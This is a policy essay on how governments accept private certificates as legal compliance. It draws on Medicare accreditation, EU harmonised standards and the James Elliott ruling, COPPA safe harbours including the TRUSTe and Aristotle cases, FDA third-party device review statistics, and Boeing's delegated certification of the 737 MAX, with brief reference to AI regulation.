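# Private certification as legal compliance: how delegated assessment has worked and what it means for AI

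## What it means for a private certificate to satisfy the law

Private certification counts as legal compliance when a government accepts a private body's certificate as proof, or part of the proof, that a firm has met a public requirement. Governments do this for hospitals, medical devices, radio equipment and cloud computing, and a few have begun to do it for AI. American hospitals are the clearest example.

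To be paid by Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, a hospital must meet health and safety rules called the Conditions of Participation. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Hospital (Accrediting Organizations)* explains that a hospital can show it meets them through a survey by a state agency, acting on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme. Alternatively, it can pass a survey by an approved private organisation, such as the Joint Commission, and skip the routine state survey.

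The legal basis is section 1865 of the Social Security Act (Social Security Administration, *Effect of Accreditation*). Once the Secretary of Health and Human Services has found that a private body's accreditation demonstrates that a hospital meets or exceeds Medicare's conditions, the Secretary "shall treat" the hospital as meeting them. For nursing facilities, the Secretary "may" do so. Under the federal regulation (eCFR, 2015), the private body recommends the hospital and CMS grants the status. ACHC (2026), one of the approved private bodies, tells its clients that accreditation comes with a recommendation that lets them bill Medicare. The surveyors who inspect the hospital work for the private body, and CMS usually grants the status without sending anyone of its own.

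The Joint Commission and ACHC are assessors, private bodies that examine a firm or product and issue a certificate or a recommendation. The hospital is the assessed firm. CMS is the overseer, the public authority that approves assessors, checks them and can remove them.

### One product through each step

Before a laboratory can test a wireless baby monitor, somebody has to specify how strong its radio signal can be, which frequencies it can use, and how the laboratory should measure them. A standard is a document of this kind that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend standards that specify performance rather than design, so that the maker can use any circuit that keeps the signal within limits. They also warn that a standard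 has to cover the danger in question. For example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord doesn't address the risk of electric shock from its heating element.

The next step is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". For the monitor, a laboratory tests a sample and writes a report. The report is only evidence, so somebody must review it, decide whether the monitor passes, and sign a statement that it does. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the maker signs it and a certificate if an independent body does.

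American law requires a certificate for transmitters like this one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, leaves certification to private firms it has approved. Their work continues after the monitor goes on sale. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the certifiers must obtain samples from the supplier or the market, check them again and report to the FCC each year, a process the trade calls surveillance.

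A certificate covers the monitor, while accreditation is formal recognition that the body issuing the certificate is competent and impartial. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which operates not for profit and exercises public authority. In American health care and education, accreditation instead means the assessor's approval of the hospital or college itself.

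None of this satisfies any law yet. The ISO/IEC vocabulary notes that it does not address "the concept of compliance." A certificate shows that the monitor meets a written list of requirements, and a legislature still has to decide what legal weight that list carries. It can do so with either of two rules.

Under one arrangement, called deemed status, the law treats the holder of an approved assessor's certificate as meeting the public requirement. Medicare uses this rule. If Congress applied it to baby monitors, a certified monitor would count as compliant unless the government found otherwise.

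The other is a presumption of conformity, which treats a requirement as met unless someone shows that it is not. The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* built European product law around it. Suppose the maker sells the same monitor in Europe under a law that follows the resolution. The law sets only "essential requirements", such as safety in normal use, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. If the maker follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has requested and the EU's Official Journal has cited, national authorities must presume that the monitor meets the requirements. The maker may use another design but must then prove that the monitor meets the essential requirements, and the resolution called for an independent body to attest to this.

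Deemed status depends on the verdict of an approved assessor. The presumption depends on meeting the standard, and it can arise without an outside assessor because the 1985 list of acceptable proofs included the manufacturer's own declaration. Neither is final, since a hospital loses its deemed status if the Secretary finds significant deficiencies, and a European government can pull a dangerous product from sale regardless of its paperwork.

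### What each link has to trust

Every scheme of this kind is a chain that runs from the legislature to the overseer, the assessor, the assessed firm and the public. Each party relies on others' work that it mostly cannot see.

The overseer relies on the legislature to have written requirements that somebody can check. In 1985 the Council wanted essential requirements to be precise enough to bind in law and to let certifiers apply them straight away where no standard existed yet. If a legislature asks only for products that are "safe", the people who write the standard end up deciding what the law requires.

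The assessor relies on the overseer to pick a standard that covers the hazard and to hold rival assessors to the same level. By 2008 the EU's legislators had concluded that overseers were not holding assessors to the same level. Their *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) describes the existing criteria as "not sufficient to ensure a uniformly high level of performance" among notified bodies, the assessors that member states designate under EU product law. The decision also links the problem to fair competition. If one assessor can cut corners without being penalized, a careful one loses customers.

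A certificate does not move responsibility off the firm, so the firm relies on the assessor to examine the right things properly. Under the same decision, a manufacturer who puts the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) on a product takes full responsibility for it. If a sloppy assessment misses a defect, the firm may learn about it from its customers.

The public relies on the firm to keep doing what it did on the day of the examination. Inspection generally shows only that the items inspected, or the batch they came from, meet the requirements, and it is little evidence about next year's batch. The public also has the least information of anyone in the chain. The Secretary may publish a private accreditor's survey only in connection with enforcement, unless the survey is of a home health agency. A patient can therefore learn that a hospital passed, but usually not what the surveyors found.

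The overseer also has to trust the assessor, since it acts on the assessor's word. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, list what an agency assumes when it relies on someone else's certificate: that the certifier is competent, that whoever produced the test results is competent, that the standard is fit for the purpose, and that the test method is good enough. All four must hold, and the law usually gives the agency some means of checking them. Before approving a Medicare accreditor, the Secretary must consider its survey procedures, its resources, how it follows up hospitals that fall short, and whether it can supply the data needed to validate its work. CMS must then keep evaluating each approved programme, under the eCFR's *Ongoing review of accrediting organizations*. Every system of oversight has a final checker that nobody checks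 in the same way. In the EU, legislators described national accreditation bodies as the "last level of control", and these bodies evaluate one another.

### Why governments delegate, and the standing objection

Officials most readily cite expertise as the reason to delegate. The 1985 resolution gave the writing of technical specifications to "organizations competent in the standardization area", on the view that ministers should decide how safe a product must be and let engineers decide how to achieve that.

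Trade mattered at least as much in Europe. Every member state had its own technical rules, so a product that was legal in one could be unsaleable in another. Harmonising those rules law by law was taking too long, and in March 1985 the British trade minister told Parliament that progress had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). If governments agreed only on essential requirements and accepted each other's certificates, one law could cover whole families of products.

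Agencies also delegate assessment because they often lack the money and staff to inspect every hospital or test every transmitter. Carnahan and Phelps advise agencies to ask whether they have the continuing resources, and a real need, to do the work themselves, and quote the US government's policy, under which private assessment can save resources, raise productivity, widen trade and improve safety "when properly conducted". Most of what can go wrong in these schemes is a failure to meet that condition.

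The record on these reasons is mixed. The European case is strong on trade. A European Commission (2011) staff paper reported that the legislation had largely succeeded in opening up trade in goods, though it also found that a significant number of non-compliant products still reached the market and that some notified bodies did unsatisfactory work. The case on speed is weaker than it was. Delegation spared legislators the work of writing the technical detail, but others still had to write it, and a harmonised standard now takes six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut that to four, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

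US officials pointed out in guidance published in the Federal Register (2000) that an agency can also cut duplication by relying on another agency's checks or accepting the supplier's own declaration, so saving effort is not an argument for private assessors in particular. The statute behind the guidance favours none of these options, and the agency has to choose one and have a reason for its choice.

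The standing objection to private assessors is that their decisions can open or close a public programme to a firm, yet voters cannot remove the people who make them. GAB Decision 678, from an appeals board of the US health department, describes what happened to Kings Park, a psychiatric hospital in New York. In May 1981 the federal agency then running Medicare told Kings Park that, based on a state survey, it still met Medicare's two special conditions for psychiatric hospitals. In August the board of the Joint Commission, a private accreditor, rejected the hospital's appeal against losing its accreditation. The law at the time made accreditation part of the definition of a psychiatric hospital, so in October the agency ended the hospital's Medicare agreement despite the state survey's findings.

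For a long time the government had little control over the Joint Commission. According to the National Academies' *Medicare* (1990), from 1965 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission or the American Osteopathic Association were "automatically" deemed to meet nearly all the health and safety requirements, and most participating hospitals qualified that way. Congress ended the Joint Commission's special position in 2008. According to the Federal Register (2015), this gave its hospital programme the same regulatory status as every other accreditor's.

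Defenders of delegation can fairly say that this answers much of the objection. Voters cannot dismiss an assessor, but they can replace the government that supervises it, and the government can withdraw the assessor's approval. The strength of this answer depends on whether the government would ever do so, which is harder when one assessor handles most of the country's hospitals.

### Four models

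Medicare came first, in 1965, when Congress tied the new programme to existing private hospital inspections. The EU's "New Approach" followed in 1985. In 1997 Congress wrote third-party review into the law governing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let private reviewers examine applications for some medical devices. FedRAMP, which began in 2011, uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services before federal agencies buy them.

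The assessed firm pays in all four schemes. They differ more in who decides. The 1985 resolution generally barred governments from vetting products before sale and left them to make spot checks on the market, so a product can reach European buyers without a public official's approval. In the three American schemes, a public authority makes the final decision.

| Scheme | Who assesses | Who pays | Who takes the final decision |
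|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare hospital accreditation (1965) | Private accreditors such as the Joint Commission | The hospital | CMS |
| EU New Approach (1985) | The manufacturer, or a notified body where the law requires one | The manufacturer | The notified body on its certificate, then the manufacturer, who declares conformity |
| FDA third-party review (1997) | Private reviewers with FDA recognition | The device maker | The FDA |
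| FedRAMP (2011) | Private security assessors with official recognition | The cloud provider | Federal officials, who authorise use of the service |

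## Deciding what legal protection the certificate gives

A government that accepts private certificates must decide what legal protection a certificate gives its holder when something goes wrong. Suppose a certified baby monitor overheats and starts a fire, the parents sue the maker, and the regulator opens an investigation. The maker's legal position depends partly on which of five legal effects the legislature gave the certificate.

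The weakest protection a certificate can give is to count as evidence. The parents have to prove their case as they would against any maker. The maker shows the court its certificate, and the judge decides how much weight to give it, which might be a lot if the assessor tested the battery and none if it tested only the radio. The regulator keeps every power it would have had without the certificate.

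A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof to the parents, who have to show that the monitor didn't meet the requirement. The regulator can still test monitors and ban them if they fail. But if nobody can establish why the monitor overheated, the maker wins. Under a presumption of this kind in the FedRAMP statute, federal agencies treat a cloud service's existing security assessment as adequate.

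With an affirmative defence, the parents must first prove their case. The maker can then avoid liability by proving that it held the certificate and met any conditions attached to it. This is more work for the maker than relying on a presumption, but the maker can win even when everyone agrees that the monitor was defective. Whether the defence also works against the regulator depends on the statute. A legislature could block the parents' claim but leave the regulator free to fine the maker or order a recall.

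Under deemed status, which US children's privacy law calls deemed compliance, a maker that qualifies counts as having followed the rule. It has to prove only that it qualifies, and the regulator then can't punish it for breaking the rule. The regulator can act only by showing that the maker doesn't qualify or by taking the status away, as Medicare officials can with a hospital. The parents may still be able to sue, because a firm can meet every regulation and still be negligent.

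The strongest effect is permission to sell. The maker needs the certificate before it can sell any monitors, so it has to prove compliance before anyone is hurt. A regulator who finds an uncertified monitor on sale doesn't need to prove that it is dangerous. FCC certification of radio transmitters works this way. The regulator can still check monitors after they go on sale and order unsafe ones off the market. In the parents' lawsuit, though, permission to sell may count as no more than evidence, a difference that a builder and a stone supplier in Dublin spent years fighting over in court.

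### The European presumption and the James Elliott ruling

The EU's presumption of conformity rests on the harmonised standard, so a notified body's certificate helps to prove that a product meets the standard but creates no presumption of its own. A national authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the product doesn't meet the standard, however good the notified body's reputation. The legal protection therefore depends largely on what kind of legal document the standard is.

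James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a bed of crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, the building became unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. It sued Irish Asphalt for the cost, blaming the stone's pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish High Court agreed in 2011. Tests on stone from the building showed that the stone didn't meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly in its sulphur content.

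Irish Asphalt appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a document written by a private standards body. The Irish court also asked whether the builder had to prove a breach with the standard's own tests, at the time of supply, and whether an Irish judge had to presume that stone made to the standard was good enough to sell.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it. The standard had legal effects even though manufacturers could prove conformity in other ways. A product that meets the standard can be sold anywhere in the EU, and national governments can't add their own requirements. Germany had lost a case in 2014 for adding them.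 The Court also pointed to the Commission's close monitoring of the drafting.

The builder won on the other two questions. The directive aimed to remove barriers to trade, so its presumption covers only access to the market. An Irish judge hearing a contract claim could accept later tests by other methods, and didn't have to presume that the stone was fit for sale. A supplier can therefore sell stone legally in every member state and still be liable to a buyer for the damage the stone causes.

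Legal scholars were more struck by the first answer. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, wrote that only three years earlier most people had thought it obvious that standards were voluntary and not binding. They read the ruling as a warning that the Court would more actively interpret standards and review their legality. In July 2017 the European Parliament also called for more control over standards. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, also expects European judges and technical standard-setting to become more entangled.

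This matters to an official choosing the certificate's legal effect. If a private document triggers a presumption, judges will eventually have to interpret it, including any vague drafting. The fact that a court can now examine the drafters' work also partly answers the complaint that nobody elected them.

### The children's privacy safe harbour

The US Congress gave firms a stronger form of protection in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. COPPA covers operators of websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and operators who know they are collecting such children's data. They must tell parents what data they collect, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it and keep it secure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law. Under the law's *Safe harbors* section, a firm can satisfy the FTC's rules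 by following guidelines that an industry group or other private body has written and the FTC has approved. This deemed compliance is one of the incentives for self-regulation that Congress told the FTC to offer.

The FTC calls the private bodies safe harbor programs. Each one writes the guidelines and also assesses the firms that sign up to them, two jobs that European product law mostly keeps separate.

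An applicant sends the FTC its guidelines, a comparison with each provision of the federal rule, a description of its business model and an account of the technology it will use to assess members. The FTC publishes the application for comment and must decide within 180 days. The eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the text of the current rule, requires the guidelines to give children substantially the same protection as the federal rule, or more. The assessor must review every member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The discipline can be fairly light, because an assessor can comply by publicly reporting any action it takes against members or by referring firms with a pattern of violations to the FTC. The FTC took comments on Aristotle International's application from June to August 2011 and approved it in 2012.

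Deemed compliance protects a firm only if it follows the approved guidelines, so joining the programme is not enough. Because the guidelines have to match the federal rule, a firm that breaks the rule has usually broken the guidelines too and lost its protection. It can still hope for leniency, because the FTC must consider a member's history in the programme, whether the member fixed the problem and whether the assessor disciplined it before deciding whether to investigate or sue.

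People in the business tend to describe the benefit as broader than this. kidSAFE, an approved assessor, advertises that its certified products have "deemed compliance" status, which helps shield them from FTC fines. In 2021 the FTC itself wrote that companies certified as members are deemed compliant, without mentioning the condition.

#### TRUSTe and Aristotle

TRUSTe had sold privacy seals since 1997 and a children's seal since 2001. In November 2014 the FTC announced a case against it. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every sealholder each year, but it skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also recertified clients whose privacy policies still called TRUSTe a non-profit, although it had become a for-profit company in 2008.

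The complaint counts all of TRUSTe's seals together, so it doesn't show how many of the skipped reviews were of children's sites. Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* reports TRUSTe's reply that the skipped reviews were less than 10% of its recertifications in the period. That is a fair point about TRUSTe's overall diligence, but a parent looking at a site's seal couldn't tell whether that site's review had been skipped.

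The FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving the public, which is illegal for any American business, rather than with failing as a COPPA assessor. TRUSTe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's final order of March 2015, it paid $200,000 and had to include a sworn account of its assessment methods in its annual COPPA report for ten years. It remained an approved assessor.

New York's attorney general then found problems with the reviews TRUSTe did carry out. He had found that two former TRUSTe clients, Roblox and Hasbro, broke the law through third-party tracking on their sites, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. In April 2017 TRUSTe agreed to pay $100,000. According to the allegations described in Hunton's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement* (2017), TRUSTe's scans had missed most or all of the children's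 pages on 32 customers' sites, and it had certified some sites despite information that they didn't comply. Stein's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017) adds that TRUSTe had accepted clients' assurances without checking them.

The New York cases also give a rough idea of how much membership was worth. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000 over tracking on children's sites, while Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's programme, paid no fine. These are only four companies, and Hasbro's case may have differed in other ways. Still, Hasbro seems to have benefited from membership even though, on a strict reading, it shouldn't have had deemed compliance, since a site with forbidden trackers was presumably breaking TRUSTe's guidelines too.

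In two decades, Aristotle was the first assessor to lose its place on the FTC's list, which had seven at the time. Early in 2021 the FTC warned the company that it might not be monitoring its members properly. The FTC found the reply inadequate, and its staff told Aristotle that they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June. Firms that had paid it to join could no longer get favourable treatment from the FTC because of their assessor's failings.

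#### The 2025 changes

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened the supervision of assessors. Each assessor's annual report must now name every member and approved service, list the firms that have left, describe the assessor's business model and include copies of complaints about members breaking the assessor's guidelines. Assessors must also publish lists of the products they have certified, and from 2028 they must report every three years on the technology they use. Their yearly review of each member must now cover data security as well as privacy. The new rules for firms became enforceable on 22 April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), and several of the assessors' duties started in 2025.

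Some assessors objected to reviewing members' security. kidSAFE argued that this was beyond assessors' competence and would raise fees. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which runs a programme for the games industry, thought the change would turn assessors into security auditors. Another commenter predicted that start-ups would leave if fees rose. But the Children's Advertising Review Unit, a third assessor, said it had been reviewing members' security for over 20 years, and the FTC went ahead with the change.

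The FTC declined to make assessors publish their reviews, which one commenter had wanted so that parents could compare them. It said the reviews may contain confidential information, and that assessors might stop flagging problems if the public could read them. It also decided against adding rules on conflicts of interest, although one commenter had pointed out that assessors have an incentive to have more members. In 2021 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau had called the same arrangement "a clear conflict of interest." The FTC now expects better reporting to be enough.

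The changes left the protection itself alone. The paragraph that deems member firms compliant was relettered, and nobody commented on it. BBB National Programs, which runs the Children's Advertising Review Unit, says in *Foghorn Whistle Blows* that it expects the changes to help parents and policymakers see the value of safe harbours. That depends a good deal on the assessors' findings, which parents still can't read.

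### What protection does to a firm's incentives

Critics of these schemes worry that protection gives firms less reason to be careful, especially when the certificate limits claims by injured people. An early version of California's SB 813 would have limited such claims against certified AI developers.

Suppose, for example, that a firm can spend $1 million on extra care that cuts the chance of a $50 million harm by five percentage points. If the firm is fully liable, the care reduces its expected damages by $2.5 million, so it spends the money. If a certificate shields it from 80% of its liability, the same care saves it only $0.5 million. The firm then doesn't spend the $1 million, and the expected harm to others rises by $2.5 million.

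The firm takes care as long as its share of the liability, multiplied by $2.5 million, exceeds $1 million, so its share must be more than 40%. A shield above 60% removes the incentive, and a smaller one leaves it in place. A modest amount of protection might therefore do no harm, depending on how much the care costs compared with the damage it prevents.

Defenders of protection reply that these schemes are voluntary, and firms won't pay for an assessment without getting something in return. If the assessor insists on the extra care, the firm must take it to be certified, so its private incentive matters less. This reply is strongest when the firm wouldn't have been careful without the certificate. Suppose the care cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, but injured people recover only 30% of their losses because many never find out who was responsible. A certificate costs $0.1 million and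 again shields the firm from 80% of what it would have paid.

| What the firm does | Cost of care ($m) | Fee ($m) | Expected damages it pays ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no care | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No certificate, takes care | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Certificate from an assessor that checks for the care | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Certificate from an assessor that doesn't check | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

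Without the scheme, this firm doesn't take the extra care. If every assessor checks properly, the firm joins and takes care, and the expected harm falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. Even though the firm pays less compensation, the public's uncompensated losses fall from $3.5 million to $2.35 million. But if some assessors don't check, the firm does best by using one of them. The public's uncompensated losses then rise to $4.7 million, which is worse than having no scheme.

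The two sides disagree more about facts than about logic. The critics assume that without a certificate, a firm would face nearly full liability. That seems doubtful in children's privacy, because parents can't easily see a tracker on a website and nobody knows how many violations regulators miss. The critics also assume that the certificate protects a firm regardless of what it does. Under COPPA it doesn't, at least on paper, since a firm has to follow the guidelines to be deemed compliant.

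The defenders' argument depends on firms joining for the legal protection, and there is some evidence that they do. PRIVO, another approved assessor, promises members in *What is a COPPA Safe Harbor and why work with one* that in most circumstances they will face its own procedures instead of formal FTC action and fines. The law firm ZwillGen made the same point in the title of its article, *Want to Reduce the Likelihood of an FTC COPPA Action?* (2014). These are sales pitches, or close to it, and they show that sellers think protection attracts customers, but not that firms became more careful after joining. Some may have been careful already and wanted the seal to reassure parents.

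Defenders also assume that the assessor checks, and this is where the COPPA record is worst. TRUSTe skipped reviews and, according to New York, scanned the wrong pages. The FTC had similar doubts about Aristotle. These are two of a small number of assessors, and nobody has published a comparison of members' and non-members' practices. I would still give this record more weight than the sales pitches, because it covers what assessors did.

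A legislature can partly guard against assessors that don't check by making the protection lapse if the firm turns out to have skipped the required care. In the example, a firm with a lax certificate would then risk paying its full $1.5 million in expected damages instead of $0.3 million. Finding a lax assessor would still be cheaper unless the firm expected to get caught a little over 70% of the time. COPPA isn't set up to catch firms that often. The FTC receives only an aggregated summary of the assessors' reviews each year and has to request the individual results.

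## Deciding how much of the decision to hand over

Once a government has settled what a certificate does for its holder, it has to choose who decides whether to grant one. The assessor can make a recommendation for an official to accept or reject, or it can make the decision itself and the official can act on it. Officials who keep the decision can catch a bad assessment, but only by spending time on the file, and governments usually used assessors to save that time. The FDA kept the final decision on medical devices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, signed the certificate for Boeing's 737 MAX but left most of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

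### How FDA third-party review works

Most devices that the FDA reviews before sale go through a process called a 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The maker of a new blood-pressure cuff, for example, would compare it with an existing cuff and explain any differences. Normally the maker sends its application to the FDA and pays the agency a fee. Under the third-party scheme, it sends the application to a private assessor, which the FDA calls a third party review organization, and pays the assessor instead.

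Outside assessors can review only some devices. FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization* (2024), its guidance for assessors, excludes the highest-risk class. An assessor that wants to review permanent implants or life-support devices must give a detailed public health justification. The FDA also considers whether it understands the type of device well, whether it can share the information an assessor would need, and whether the review calls for several kinds of expertise. Devices with complex clinical data usually stay with the FDA, while most laboratory tests qualify. The FDA can also remove a type of device from the scheme because of a safety problem, as it did with duodenoscopes, the flexible tubes doctors pass into the small intestine, after infections linked to poor cleaning.

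These limits are sensible, but they also restrict how much work the scheme can save the FDA, because the files that take its reviewers longest are probably the ones it won't hand over.

FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* divides the process into four stages:

- In stage A, the assessor reviews the file, gets the firm to fix any faults, and sends the FDA the file, a memo explaining its reasoning and a recommendation.
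- In stage B, FDA staff check whether they have everything they need. If they do, they decide, and the process ends. If they don't, they ask the assessor for more and put the file on hold.
- In stage C, the assessor takes the FDA's questions to the firm and sends back an updated file and memo.
- In stage D, FDA staff review the new material and make the final decision.

The law gives the FDA 30 days to decide, not counting holds. During the review, the FDA talks to the assessor rather than the firm, so that neither the FDA nor the firm can bypass the assessor. The FDA relies on the assessor's memo to understand the reasons for its recommendation, and tells assessors to explain why a section of the file is adequate rather than just say that it is. It also asks them to watch for and report firms that approach several assessors in search of the most lenient.

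### What the FDA did with the recommendations

Between October 2022 and March 2026, 233 files from assessors reached a final outcome, and the assessors had recommended clearance in all of them. The FDA cleared 203 of the devices and refused nine. The other 21 files ended without a decision, mostly because the firm withdrew.

A record of 233 favourable recommendations and no unfavourable ones may reflect leniency, but it doesn't prove it. Assessors get firms to fix faults before the FDA sees the file. A firm whose device can't pass has good reason to give up at that point, and the FDA starts counting only when it accepts a file. Some weak applications also never enter the scheme, because a firm that has failed to get clearance for a device can't take the same device to an assessor. To tell whether assessors are lenient, an official would need to know how many firms dropped out during stage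 A, which the FDA's figures don't include.

The FDA's own decisions are better evidence. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives the results for firms that applied directly over the same period. Excluding withdrawals and similar outcomes, the FDA refused 9 of 212 devices submitted through assessors and 407 of 9,693 submitted directly, or about 4.2% of each group. With only nine refusals, the true rate for assessors could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. Still, one might have expected the FDA to refuse a smaller share of the assessors' files, since the devices were simpler and had already been screened.

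On the other hand, the FDA asked for more information much less often than it did with direct applications. It made 64 requests across the 233 files, or roughly one for every four. Direct applications averaged nearly 1.7 rounds of review, which implies about two requests for every three files. So the assessors seem to catch many of the gaps that FDA staff would otherwise have to ask about, although simpler devices must explain some of the difference.

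The nine refusals also give a rough idea of how much it matters that the FDA makes the final decision. A refusal means only that the firm hadn't shown its device was equivalent to one already on sale, not that the device was dangerous. But if the assessors' decisions had been final, all nine devices could have gone on the market.

### Whether the scheme saved anything

The scheme is very small. The FDA accepted 77 files from assessors in the fiscal year ending September 2023, 68 the next year and 67 the year after. Two assessors, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, handled 204 of these 212 files, and no other assessor completed more than four in any year.

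Firms that used an assessor also waited longer on average than firms that went straight to the FDA:

| Fiscal year | Files through assessors | Average days to decision | Days with the FDA | Files sent straight to the FDA | Average days to decision | Days with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 158 | 31 | 3,858 | 141 | 75 |
| 2024 | 68 | 149 | 29 | 3,555 | 143 | 75 |
| 2025 | 67 | 141 | 41 | 3,984 | 129 | 74 |

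Time on the assessors' route is counted from the day the assessor receives the file, and most of it is spent in stage A. In 2023 the average file spent 102 days there, including the time the firm took to fix faults. If anything, the comparison favors the assessors, because the direct figures include harder devices that assessors aren't allowed to review.

A few very slow files push up these averages, including one from 2023 that took 743 days. The median for assessors' files that year was 109 days. The median for direct applications was between 97 and 155 days, so a typical firm probably waits about as long either way.

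The 2025 averages will change as the FDA finishes the remaining files. At the end of March 2026 it still had six of the assessors' files and 528 direct ones to decide. The FDA's average of 106 days for the assessors' fiscal 2026 files may overstate the improvement on 2025, because it covers only the 28 files finished by March 2026 and omits 15 that were still pending. Slow files are the last to be counted. The 2025 average for the assessors' files rose in the same way. It was 113 days in the September 2025 edition of FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, when 17 files were pending. Six months later, 11 of those had closed and the average had risen to 141.

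Over the three years, a file reviewed by an assessor spent a little under half as long with the FDA as a direct one did. Days aren't the same as staff hours, but if they are a fair guide, the FDA saved a bit more than half of its usual work on each of these files. Assessors handled 1.8% of the files, so the FDA saved about 1% of its 510(k) workload, before subtracting the work of approving, training and auditing the assessors. Even if the FDA had cleared all of these files without reading them, it would have saved less than 2%. McCarty (2022), in *Third-party reviews of 510(k) applications trending nearly flat since 2018*, had already described the effect on the FDA's workload as modest.

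The scheme has saved the FDA very little, and on average it hasn't saved firms any time. Some firms may still have good reasons to use it, since a quarter of the 2023 files were finished within 55 days and a small firm might value an assessor that answers its calls. But assessors aren't allowed to act as consultants, which limits how much they can help.

### Why few firms use it

In 2008 assessors handled about 9% of 510(k) files. Minutes of a November 2025 meeting between FDA officials and device makers list two problems with the scheme (FDA, 2025). FDA staff routinely re-review the assessors' files, which limits the value to firms and the saving to the agency. Each assessor also sees so few devices of any one type that its reviewers don't get enough practice to do the work well.

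The reviewers' inexperience and the FDA's re-reviews make each other worse. Inexperienced reviewers write weaker memos, so FDA staff go back to the original file. The re-review delays the firm, other firms hear about it and apply directly to the FDA, and the reviewers get even less practice.

The FDA has been trying to end routine re-review since its 2017 agreement with the industry on the fees that fund its device reviews. Device makers are still asking for this. According to FDA minutes, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association requested reforms that would eliminate re-reviews. The draft of the next agreement, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, repeats the aim and lists training, audits and access to redacted FDA memos as the means. In *FDA's Third Party Review Program is Ready for the Next Pandemic*, Lenz (2024) was disappointed that the 2024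 guidance made no meaningful change likely to increase use of the program.

Meanwhile, private assessors have to compete with direct FDA review, which is becoming more attractive. The draft agreement lowers the target for the average 510(k) from 128 days in fiscal 2028 to 112 in 2032. According to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, the agency's fees are due to fall in 2028, and 51% of 510(k) applicants already qualify as small businesses, which can get reduced fees.

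The FDA had more success when it hired an outside reviewer itself. Makers of Covid-19 tests sent it a surge of requests for emergency authorisation, and it contracted with one organisation, which was not a 510(k) assessor, to review more than a hundred of them. That is more than all the 510(k) assessors together handle in a year. The FDA still made the final decisions. Because it also chose which requests to send, the contractor got a steady supply of similar files, which the 510(k) assessors lack.

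Another option is to make the assessor's decision final for the simplest devices. Firms would get a quicker answer, more of them would use the scheme, and assessors would get the practice they need. On the present record, about one device in 25 would reach the market against the FDA's judgement. That might be acceptable for a blood-pressure cuff, but it would be much less acceptable for a test that decides whether a patient gets treated. The rate could also be higher than the present record suggests, because assessors now know that the FDA will read their work.

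### Boeing's unit and the 737 MAX

The FAA had handed over far more. American law lets it appoint private individuals to do certification work on its behalf, and for decades many of them were engineers who worked for the manufacturers. The FAA appointed each one, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under a rule issued in 2005, the agency began to authorise whole organisations instead. Boeing's unit, which the FAA approved in 2009, had roughly 1,500 members. Boeing chose, paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit.

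A member of the unit, known as an authorised representative, did work that an FAA engineer would otherwise have done, such as reading a safety analysis and finding that part of the aircraft met the regulations. The FAA could keep any part of the work for its own engineers. It kept much of the work on the MAX at first, but by late 2016 it had handed most of it to Boeing's unit. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

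Formally, the FAA made the final decision, just as the FDA does. But the FDA gets a memo and the full file for every device, while the FAA's engineers hadn't reviewed much of the work behind the MAX's certificate and depended on Boeing to tell them about anything unusual.

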